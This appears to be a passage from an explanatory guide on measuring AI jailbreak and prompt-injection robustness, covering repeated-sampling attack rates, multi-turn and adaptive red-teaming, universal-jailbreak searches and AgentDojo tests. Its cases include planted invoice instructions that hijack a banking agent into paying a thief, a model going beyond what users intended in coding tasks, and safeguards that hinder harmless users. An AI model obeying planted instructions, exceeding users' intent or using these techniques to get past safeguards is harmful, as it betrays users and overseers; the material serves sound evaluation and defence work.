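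The bank's tester counted ten of 50 responses as successes because a customer could have used them. Suppose that in another eight the assistant tried to comply but got the facts wrong. The bank could report that its safeguards failed on 18 requests (36%) and that customers got usable help on ten (20%). The 20% rate measures the harm this version could do, but the 36% rate is the better guide to whether the safeguards need work, because a more capable model behind the same filter might answer the other eight correctly.

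## Experiments on the number of attempts

Suppose the bank finds a reliable judge and runs its test again. The assistant still gives usable answers to ten of the 50 requests, a one-shot rate of 20%. But a customer who gets a refusal can send the same message again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the second reply may differ from the first. The bank also needs to know how quickly the rate rises with the number of attempts, K.

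### How extra attempts raise the rate

For a single request, let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that an attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

any-of-K rate = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 1%, this gives about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392, although the chance per attempt never changes.

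The formula applies to a single request, and an average over many requests can hide large differences between them. The bank's 20% could mean that every request succeeds with probability 0.2. Ten attempts per request would then raise the rate to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. It could also mean that a fifth of the requests always succeed and the others never do, in which case the rate after ten attempts is still 20%. One pass through the 50 requests can't distinguish these cases, but a second pass probably would. About two requests should succeed both times in the first case, and ten in the second.

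Real systems usually fall somewhere in between. For a given average, the any-of-K rate is highest when all requests are equally vulnerable, so putting the average into the formula tends to overstate the danger. Calculating the any-of-K rate for each request and then averaging the results avoids this error.

### 392 responses against one

The comparison between attacks that scored 89% and 31% comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. Their attack, which scored 89%, left each request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. They collected eight responses from Llama 2 13B Chat with each of 49 combinations of settings. A scoring model chose the most promising of the 392 responses, and a judge decided whether it was a success. The rival attack ran a 500-step search for a string of characters to add to the request, but the researchers collected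 only one response, using the final string.

To make the comparison conceptually coherent, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the rival attack 392 attempts too, by testing 392 of the strings it produced during its search. Without such a test, the published rates don't show which attack is better.

They also repeated part of the experiment, collecting 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every combination of settings. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest values of temperature, the main control on randomness, but the any-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but it gave others a small chance where they had had almost none. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-shot average, but the new small chances mattered much more over 49 attempts.

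The attack thus appeared strong on this model mostly because it combined random settings with many attempts. The settings may matter more on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, where the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature.

### Asking again without an attack

Attack papers often include a baseline, the success rate of the plain request. This baseline is misleading if the attack gets many attempts and the plain request gets only one. Chu and colleagues compared jailbreaks on 160 prompts, many of them harmless. They gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts, but their baseline for Llama 2 7B Chat, 31%, used a single response.

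When Chouldechova and colleagues sent this model each of the same unmodified prompts 50 times, the rate reached 83%. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88%, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little.

The 83% probably overstates how often the model did something wrong. The model was right to answer some of the prompts, and the temperature of 2.0, twice the highest value in the 2023 experiments, makes incoherent text more likely. Even so, a jailbreak that succeeds on 60% of requests in 50 attempts may be no more effective than asking the plain question 50 times. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new jailbreak show that it beats this baseline.

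A follow-up experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* used a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in a common program for running models. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times. With one response per request, none of their three judges had found any successes.

| Judge | One response | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 0% | 100% |
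| Classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Rubric judge | 0% | 50% |

The 100% means only that every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. Some of the outputs were incoherent text containing words from the request. One author read the outputs without fixed criteria and put the success rate at about 42%, or 21 of the 50 requests. The author's judgments still agreed closely with the rubric judge's on the responses that the judge had passed.

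A success rate of zero on one attempt is compatible with a rate of 50% after 100 attempts. If each request had a 0.7% chance of success per attempt, trying all 50 requests once would most likely produce no successes, yet 100 attempts at each would succeed on about half of them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers unlikely without ruling them out. They present this only as a hypothesis, because repeated sampling also produces more nonsense that a judge may mistake for a success.

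The judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts, as real successes do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would count 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 attempts, even if every response was safe. After 100 attempts, the figure would be 63%. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, and a judge that keeps misreading responses to the same few requests would inflate the count less. To check a judge for an any-of-K test, people should therefore read all K responses to a sample of requests and decide whether any really succeeded, rather than only measure the judge's accuracy on single responses.

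### Rankings that depend on the budget

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. In their other follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues retested two attacks on Vicuna 7B, using the rubric judge. Repeated rewriting had originally scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and the story template had scored 32% with a single response. When the researchers allowed each attack five candidate responses per request, rewriting fell to 16% and the story template rose to 66%.

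The number of responses does not fully explain the reversal. The rewriting attack also lost four of its five starting points, and each revision builds on the one before, so the search explored fewer kinds of prompt. The attack also makes extra calls to rewrite and assess its prompts, so the attacks use different amounts of computing even when they produce the same number of candidate responses. Nguyen and colleagues ran each version only once.

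The story template's results also suggest that some requests were much harder than others. If all 50 requests had the same 32% chance of success on each attempt, five independent attempts would have succeeded on about 85% of them, but the observed figure was 66%.

In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared the success rates of 11 attacks at equal numbers of calls to the target model. One attack uses a second model to refine the prompt through a branching search, and another sends randomly altered copies of the request. They tested the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with 200 HarmBench requests. After five calls, the search had succeeded on 60.5% of requests and the random alterations on 43.5%. After 100 calls, the random alterations had succeeded on 96.0% and the search on 91.5%. An evaluator could therefore make either attack look stronger by choosing the number of calls.

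He and colleagues recommend publishing the full curve of attack success rate against number of calls, together with the average number of calls used per request. An attack stops when it succeeds, and a request on which it never succeeds counts as using the full call budget. The average can distinguish between attacks with the same final success rate. Two attacks they tested reached 96.0% on Llama 3.1 8B within 100 calls, but one used 17.9 calls on average and the other 27.4.

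Other researchers prefer to measure total computation. He and colleagues object that outsiders usually can't measure the computation a closed model uses, but can count calls exactly. Providers can also limit calls. But counting calls to the target leaves out the attacker's own preparation, so He and colleagues report calls to the attacker's model separately. The attack that needed the fewest calls to the target, 3.9 on average, involved a great deal of rewriting beforehand.

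### Predicting the rate for larger K

Testing every request 1,000 times takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to predict the result from fewer attempts. The simplest method estimates p for each request from, say, 100 attempts and puts the estimates into the any-of-K formula. This tends to underestimate the rate, because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimate of zero. A request with a true success chance of 0.5% per attempt has a 61% probability of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but is almost certain to produce at least one in 1,000.

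Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate how the chances are spread across requests. They fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. For large K, the curve implies that

share of requests still unbroken ≈ C / Kᵃ,

where C is a constant and the exponent a depends on how many requests have chances close to zero. If there are many such requests, a is small and the rate rises slowly. With a = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts halve the unbroken share, so 40% after 100 attempts becomes 20% after 1,000. (One passage in the paper says that risk grows rapidly when the exponent is small, which contradicts its own formula.)

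Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict how often at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. The method's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the actual rate was 75.2%, and the new method predicted 74.3% while the simple one predicted 63.4%.

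That attack had a higher success rate on the first attempt than random changes to the text, but the random changes overtook it by the 15th attempt and reached 92.6% after 1,000. The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In one case it predicted 466 attempts for a rate of 95%, and the true number was 484.

Later work questions whether one smooth curve fits every attack. Among the requests that succeeded at least once, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found one group that succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail that rarely did. A large share of requests never succeeded in 100 attempts, so the researchers added a group of requests that can never succeed to their statistical model. The predicted success rate then levels off below 100% instead of eventually approaching it. It is hard to tell from the data which prediction is right, because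 a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt still has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the success rate does not follow a fixed power law in the number of attempts, as the formula above assumes. Its experiments used 400 prompts, with up to about 10,000 attempts at each. Late in such a test, only the hardest prompts have yet to succeed, and their individual chances of success determine the shape of the curve. Predictions far beyond the tested range therefore depend on which few hard prompts the test happened to include.

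### Reporting more than the best result

Attempts can also differ in the version of the attack they use. An attacker may try several templates or settings, and researchers often publish only the best one. Maple and colleagues propose reporting the spread of results, using a figure they call the Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM):

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

A value of 0 means that all versions worked equally well, and a value near 1 means that the published figure comes from an unusually successful version. This measure is paired with union coverage, the share of requests that at least one version breaks.

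Both measures were also applied to PAIR, the attack in which another model refines the prompt. Combining three templates with one, two or three rounds of refinement gave nine versions. On Mistral 7B, the best version scored 69% and the mean was 39.7%, so the VSM was (69 − 39.7) / 69, or 0.425. With three rounds, at least one of the three templates succeeded on 88% of requests. For the 36 variants of the encoding attack, the VSM was between 0.80 and 0.86 on all three models, so the best variant scored at least five times the average.

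Maple and colleagues agree that the best ASR should be published, but they argue that attackers can use more than one template. This is their reply to the objection that only the best ASR matters because attackers will use the best template. A developer who defends only against that template may leave requests exposed to the others.

A weakness of union coverage is that trying three templates also means making three attempts. After one round on Mistral 7B, the templates scored 19%, 17% and 24% separately and 48% together. Three independent attempts with those success rates, on equally vulnerable requests, would break about 49% of them. The gain could therefore come from the extra attempts alone. Running the best template three times would test this, but Maple and colleagues ran only one search per version.

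The VSM also depends on which versions the researchers include. Adding ten versions that never work would lower the mean and raise the VSM without changing the attack. Both figures should come with a list of the versions tried, and ideally the result of every attempt on every request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that flawed comparisons often cannot be corrected afterwards because researchers did not keep such detailed records.

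### Which K fits which attacker

For a casual user, the one-shot rate or a K of two or three is usually appropriate. At the bank, a casual user is a customer who types a forbidden question, perhaps asks once more, and gives up. An any-of-392 rate would greatly exaggerate what that customer is likely to get.

A persistent attacker can automate the attempts, so the bank needs the whole curve up to the largest K the attacker could reach. If the model can be downloaded, no provider can stop the attempts, and only time and computing power limit K. The same concern applies to an agent that repeatedly reads planted instructions.

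A large K is also realistic only if the attacker can recognize a success. Someone who wants working software can run each answer, but a novice who receives 392 chemical recipes may not know which one is right. In the repeat of the 2023 experiment, the ASR was only modestly lower when a scoring model chose the response than when the judge did. However, the scoring model and the judge had the same kind of training on similar data, so they probably made many of the same mistakes, and a novice could be much worse at choosing than the scoring model.

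When a provider bans abusive accounts, K is the number of attempts an attacker gets before the ban. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of success before a ban is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%.

Without bans, a patient attacker would eventually succeed. Even with bans, an attacker who can open ten accounts has about an 84% chance of succeeding with at least one, so the protection depends heavily on how hard it is to get a new account. The bank checks its customers' identities, so bans protect it better than they would a free public chatbot.

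Limiting attempts protects some systems more than others. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested one automated attack on four models with 50 harmful goals and found that limiting attempts made the stronger models much more robust but had little effect on the weaker ones. A weak model may fail before the attacker reaches any reasonable limit. Limits are also less useful when attackers prepare their prompts elsewhere, as with one attack in He and colleagues' comparison that needed only 3.9 calls to the target on average. The bank should therefore base K on its own rules for bans and message limits, and test with attacks that use those few attempts well.

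## Tests with attackers who adapt

An attacker makes the most of a few attempts by reading each refusal and changing the next message to suit. A fixed set of prompts can't do this, because somebody chose every message before the target had replied to any of them. In an adaptive test, the attacker chooses each message in the light of the conversation so far:

P′ₜ = A(P, P′₁, R₁, …, P′ₜ₋₁, Rₜ₋₁),

where P is the base request, P′ₜ is the message on turn t, R₁ to Rₜ₋₁ are the target's earlier responses, and A is the attacker's way of choosing. A fixed test shows how often certain messages work. An adaptive test shows how often a particular attacker succeeds within a particular budget, so the result describes the attacker as well as the target. If the bank hires a better red teamer, its attack success rate (ASR) will probably rise even though the assistant hasn't changed.

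*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack dynamic only if it searches against the live target and changes with the results. By this definition, a follow-up message is static if the tester sends it regardless of the model's reply, so a conversation with several turns isn't necessarily adaptive. A prompt is also static if another model rewrote it without seeing any replies.

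Adaptive tests are hard to repeat. Two systems that refuse in different ways receive different messages, so a tester can't compare their answers prompt by prompt. Human red teamers improve with practice, which may make the system they attack second look weaker. If the attacker is itself a language model, upgrading it can raise the attack success rate (ASR) even when the target hasn't changed. Testers can reduce these problems by fixing the attacker's version and budget, varying the order of the systems and running the whole test several times. They can also replay saved conversations against other models, but the test is then no longer adaptive, because the messages don't change in response to the new model's answers.

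OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July 2026, describes this instability in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI tested the models, without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, against attackers that probe, adapt and escalate over a conversation. The score reflects the worst case. With a large attack budget, the model has to withstand every scenario and the judge has to mark every one correctly, so OpenAI expects the score to vary more. It calls the results, including apparent declines from earlier models, "directional rather than definitive".

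### People against published defences

Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave an early example of how much the kind of attacker can matter in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They chose defences whose developers had reported single-digit ASRs against automated single-turn attacks. Human red teamers who attacked over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time on 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. The red teamers also recovered sensitive biological knowledge from models that had undergone machine unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove such knowledge.

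Human attackers still did better when Li and colleagues counted a goal as achieved if any of six automated attacks succeeded, so having a single try does not fully explain the automated attacks' lower success rate. Because the human attackers also had longer conversations, the study can't separate the effect of their skill from that of the extra turns. It does show that the single-digit success rates of automated attacks didn't predict how well a patient person could do. In 2025, researchers found the same weakness in a wider range of published defences, which did far worse against adaptive attackers than their developers had first reported.

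Li and colleagues released 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts, or about five each. Other researchers can use them to test new defences with little effort, but the prompts don't change in response to the defence being tested.

### One message or several

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), published by Cisco in May 2026, compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It reports results for 30,090 single prompts (2,006 per model) and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. In the conversations, the attacker could change approach from one turn to the next. The table gives selected results, and some of its single-turn rates are calculated from the published differences.

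| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The five Claude models all had single-turn attack success rates below 4% and multi-turn rates between 11% and 16%. GPT-5.4's rate was about one-twelfth of Amazon's Nova 2 Lite's when attackers sent one message, but about three times as high when they held a conversation. A company that compared only the two models' single-turn rates might well choose the wrong one for a product that has to withstand long conversations.

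In the Nova results, the attack success rate is 26 to 35 points lower in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. This is odd because an attacker with several turns can begin with the message that works best on its own and stop if it succeeds, so extra turns should never hurt. If both tests had used the same requests and the best available attacks, and had counted success by goal, the multi-turn rate could not have been lower. The drop must therefore come partly from other differences between the tests. They seem to use different material, since the single-turn results cover content such as profanity and hate speech, while the multi-turn categories include murder and illegal logging. The multi-turn rate also counts attacks rather than goals, with about 4.8 attacks in each conversation, which tends to lower it.

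This also affects the models whose rates rose. Some of Gemini 3 Pro's 55-point increase may come from different requests rather than adaptation. The ranking within each test is more reliable because every model faced the same kind of test.

Turning on reasoning, which makes the model work through a problem before it answers, cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn ASR from 88.30% to 43.47% under otherwise identical conditions. It also lowered the single-turn ASR by about ten points. Timm and colleagues likewise say that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak, because it gives them more chance to detect a suspicious request. A published ASR for Grok 4.1 Fast is therefore of little use without the reasoning setting.

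Differences among the safer models are less certain than the decimal places imply. Each model faced about 466 attacks in 97 conversations. For Claude Opus 4.5, the margin of error is about 2.9 points if the attacks are independent. But attacks in the same conversation are likely to succeed or fail together, and if they always did, the margin would be 6.3 points, which is wider than the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose rate was 16.20%.

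In Conley and Chang's multi-turn tests, attack success varied much more between models than between strategies. Across all 15 models, role-play had the highest success rate of the five strategies they analysed, at 29.89%, and gradual escalation the lowest, at 20.04%. Within each strategy, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. The results for particular harms are much weaker evidence, because most are based on five attacks per model.

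Cisco sells security products and benefits if companies decide that a model's own refusals are not enough. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but outsiders have limited ways to check them. Cisco's researchers selected the prompts partly for their high success rates, and Conley and Chang relied on the existing verdicts on each attack without rechecking them. The results are also for models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says that such guardrails reduce the risk without removing it. That is plausible, but this study didn't measure the size of the reduction.

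### A search for reusable attacks

Cisco's rates count each successful attack once, whether or not it would work on another request. FAR.AI, the safety research organization that tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, instead looks for universal jailbreaks. The technical report on its leaderboard, by Timm and colleagues, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. A technique counts as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of these five domains.

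FAR.AI assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public papers, code collections and online forums. They include role-play, appeals to false authority, changes of encoding and scripted follow-up messages. The blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations, which is too many to test, so the researchers drew 1,000 at random. An experienced red teamer put together another 500.

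Each combination went through up to three stages for each model and domain. It had to succeed on at least four of eight requests, then on 12 of 24 others, and finally on 54 of the full 72. This saves a great deal of money because most combinations fail at the first stage. It also discards few good ones, since a combination that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing that stage.

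All these attacks are static, meaning that the red teamer used past experience to choose combinations but did not revise them after seeing the target's replies. Timm and colleagues left dynamic attacks for a later version because of their cost. The leaderboard's test thus falls between a fixed set of attacks and an adaptive attacker, since the red teamer searches widely for a weakness but doesn't follow up a refusal.

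| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The search found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Choosing combinations with expert judgment rather than at random raised the share that worked from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. An evaluation that used only random combinations would have greatly understated how vulnerable these two models are to an experienced attacker.

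Many of the 448 combinations share the same effective parts, so fixing one weakness might stop dozens of them. Random and expert combinations tended to succeed in the same domains, which suggests the expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search could already find.

The judge was probably too strict. To count an attack as successful, it required high scores for compliance and relevance, and at least half of a list of harmful details. Against human labels on 600 responses, it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those error rates applied evenly, a technique would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% on average. In biology, where the judge missed a third of successful attacks, a technique that worked on every request would score about 67%.

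The search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models in the table, and the judge's strictness may be part of the reason. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same method found ten biological jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3. The judge is also unlikely to explain the difference between the strong and weak models, since people read 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no real successes.

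Rohin Shah, a director of safety research at Google DeepMind, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. Timm and colleagues accept that they did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. They argue that the difference between models is too large for such checks to change the comparison, and cite recent work suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models much less accurate.

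### What a search that finds nothing can show

FAR.AI uses the results in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires that none of these known or easily found attacks reliably work in the most dangerous domains. Failing the standard is strong evidence of poor security, because other developers already use defences that stop such attacks. FAR.AI notes in its technical report and its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that passing the standard doesn't show that a system is secure.

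The number of possible combinations is part of the reason. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations do. Out of 100 million combinations, up to about 300,000 could still work. An attacker who learns from failed attempts may find one of these even if picking at random never would.

Other attackers have broken models on which FAR.AI found nothing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak produced forbidden cyber content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. According to a summary by Penligent, AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to the model's launch, some within hours,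 though AISI's testers had extensive inside information.

These results don't contradict FAR.AI's. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, changes its safeguards and tests them again, so it may have fixed some of the weaknesses before FAR.AI tested the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July. Ordinary attackers also lack AISI's inside information. The two zeros for GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that it resists low-effort combinations of public techniques, but weak evidence that it would resist a skilled team with time to study it.

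In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of risks in advanced models, with benchmarks that draw on attacks by a community of more than 23,000 red teamers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, according to the tracker, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Short, scripted attacks are poorly suited to finding that kind of weakness. Gray Swan also evaluates models privately for AI developers, but says that it funds its public tests itself and controls what it publishes.

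FAR.AI's search also doesn't measure over-refusal, since all its requests are harmful. OpenAI says that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models, and admits that they can hinder harmless users. Resistance to jailbreaks also doesn't show how a model will behave when nobody attacks it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

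### What it costs to find a break

FAR.AI's best-known figures are the dollar costs of breaking each model, which news releases gave as $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, against more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues calculated the two lower figures as averages, dividing the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search found 63 for Grok, which at $58 each implies a total cost of about $3,650.

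An attacker usually needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the expected cost of finding the first. Roughly,

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried.

The attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests each survivor on another 95, for a total of 103. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a fifth of the candidates survive the first check, and one candidate in 50 is universal. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 attempts per candidate and needs about 1,350 attempts to find a universal one, which cost $67.50.

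The estimate rises if the working candidates are near-copies of each other, because an attacker searching at random has fewer separate chances to succeed with ten versions of one idea than with ten different ideas. If this correction doubles the expected search, the cost in the example becomes $135.

The estimated cost of a first break was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, in the four domains where the search found a break, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The launch post puts the price of breaking Grok in the cyber domain at $24, but the estimate for a first break there is $206. The post also says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this, since most of the jailbreaks from random search worked in only one domain and none worked on Grok 4.5 in biology.

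Timm and colleagues derived the $14,200 figure from the statistical limit on how many working combinations their search could have missed, because they found no break whose cost they could estimate. They give the same figure for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they also found no break. The figure therefore depends more on how much they searched than on how strong a particular model is, and a larger search that found nothing would raise it.

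The limit also applies only to attackers who search in this way. An expert who charges $200 an hour and finds a jailbreak in ten hours would cost $2,000, far less than $14,200. But an attacker without FAR.AI's tools would have to build or buy them. Changing the assumptions changed the dollar figures a great deal but didn't change the ranking of the models, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar figures.

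### How long it takes

AISI measures how much expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found one in every system they tested, so a pass/fail test would have given every system the same result. But the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies of AISI, reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. He credits engineering work on safeguards rather than greater intelligence in the models, and reports only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance. His definition of a universal jailbreak is stricter in one respect than FAR.AI's percentage, because the technique has to let a user carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges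 with the model, not just get one bad answer.

An attack that takes seven hours instead of ten minutes will put off many casual attackers, but a determined criminal can spend that long. The time also depends on the attacker. Experts get faster as they collect techniques, and they may slow down when a developer introduces an unfamiliar defence. If the same team attacks an old model in January and a new one in July, its extra experience tends to hide some of the improvement in the safeguards.

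If an expert gives up after 30 hours without finding a jailbreak, the result is "more than 30 hours", not 30. If the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour and the average search takes m hours, the chance of finding nothing in T hours is e^(−T/m). This equals 5% when m ≈ T/3, so at that threshold, 30 hours without success rule out only average times below about ten hours. In practice the hourly chance probably changes as the expert learns or runs out of ideas, which makes the true limit less certain.

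### Choosing between rate, time and cost

Suppose the bank gives a red teamer 50 forbidden requests and three hours to try them on each of two assistants. The red teamer gets usable answers to five requests from assistant A, each with a different trick. On assistant B, nothing works for almost three hours, and then one technique gets usable answers to 45 of the 50.

After two hours, assistant B has the better attack success rate because no attack on it has succeeded. After three hours, its rate is 90%, compared with 10% for assistant A. Finding a universal jailbreak takes about three hours for B and more than three for A, though the exact time for A is unknown. If the red teamer charges $100 an hour, the break on B costs $300, or less than $7 for each of the 45 answers. Someone who copies the technique from a forum can use it for almost nothing until the bank notices and blocks it.

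The success rate of attacks is most useful for measuring the risk from ordinary customers, who make a few requests and soon give up. For attackers who will work until they succeed, the time and cost of breaking the system are better measures, provided the tester also reports how many requests the break unlocks. Cost combines human work and computing in one measure, but it changes with wages and AI model prices, so a system can become cheaper to attack without its defenses getting weaker.

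For the most serious harms, the risk depends only partly on how well a single model resists attack. FAR.AI points out that a terrorist who meets a refusal can try another company's model, so expensive safeguards on one model do less good while an equally capable rival is easy to break. But someone who wants to misuse the bank's assistant in particular can't get the same result from a competitor's, so the bank can reasonably compare the work needed to break its own assistant with what a thief could gain.

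## Simulated agents and prompt injection

So far, the bank's assistant only talks to customers. If the bank also lets it read their messages and make payments, a thief can attack without talking to it, by putting an instruction in an invoice that an honest customer will ask the assistant to pay. Testing for this kind of indirect prompt injection requires a simulated bank, where the assistant can do its job and, if the attack works, send money to the wrong account.

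### How an injection test works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated environments: an office workspace (with email, calendar and files), the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. The agent uses tools to read and change each environment's state, meaning its stored emails, bookings or account balances. A user task is an honest request, such as paying the bill in a certain file. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

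To run one case, the program puts the attack text into a marked place in the environment, perhaps the bill. The agent receives only the user's request. It decides which tools to call and comes across the attack while reading the bill. It may then pay the bill, pay the attacker, do both or get stuck. When it stops, a short script compares the environment before and after the run, and records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

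Each user task is paired with every injection task in the same environment, which gives 629 cases.

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Running all 629 cases on GPT-4o cost about $35 in 2024. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

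Checking the state avoids most of the problems with language-model judges because it tests whether the money reached the attacker's account, regardless of how convincingly the agent describes a payment. Debenedetti and colleagues also avoided a language-model judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well. However, somebody has to write each check by hand, and the code detects only the outcomes its writer thought of. It also doesn't show whether the user would have noticed the theft.

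### Three measures

AgentDojo reports three figures for each agent:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack
- utility under attack, the share of cases in which it solves the user's task without any side effects that the attacker wanted
- targeted attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal

Suppose a bank's agent solves 16 of 20 user tasks when there is no attack, a benign utility of 80%. The tester then pairs each task with five attacker goals, which makes 100 cases. The agent completes the user's task and does nothing else in 60 cases, so utility under attack is 60%. It carries out the attacker's goal in 25, so the targeted ASR is 25%. In the other 15, it does neither. Those 15 failures would serve an attacker who only wants to disrupt the bank's service, but the targeted ASR doesn't count them.

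By these definitions, a case in which the agent pays both the bill and the thief counts towards the ASR but not towards utility under attack, so the two can't add up to more than 100%. The AgentDojo paper reports a targeted ASR of 47.7% in two tables and 57.7% in another for the same attack on GPT-4o. Utility under attack was about 50%, so only the lower figure is consistent with that limit.

The measures are most useful together when a developer adds a defence. Debenedetti and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a classifier that checks everything the tools return for injections and stops the agent if it finds one. The classifier cut the ASR to about 8%, but its false alarms also cut utility under attack from 50% to 21%. They also had the model choose the tools it would need before it read any outside text, so an agent asked to summarize emails would have no tool for sending them. This cut the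 ASR to 7.5% and raised utility under attack to 56%.

The second of these defences is limited because, in 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. This matters to the bank because an assistant that pays invoices needs the payment tool, which an attacker could also use to steal money.

### When a weak agent looks secure

A low ASR can reflect an agent's lack of skill, as when it starts to follow the planted instruction but loses track of the account number. Lack of skill is then a confound, a second factor that distorts the measurement. The table gives some of AgentDojo's 2024 results, with an imaginary agent added at the bottom.

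| Agent | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Targeted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
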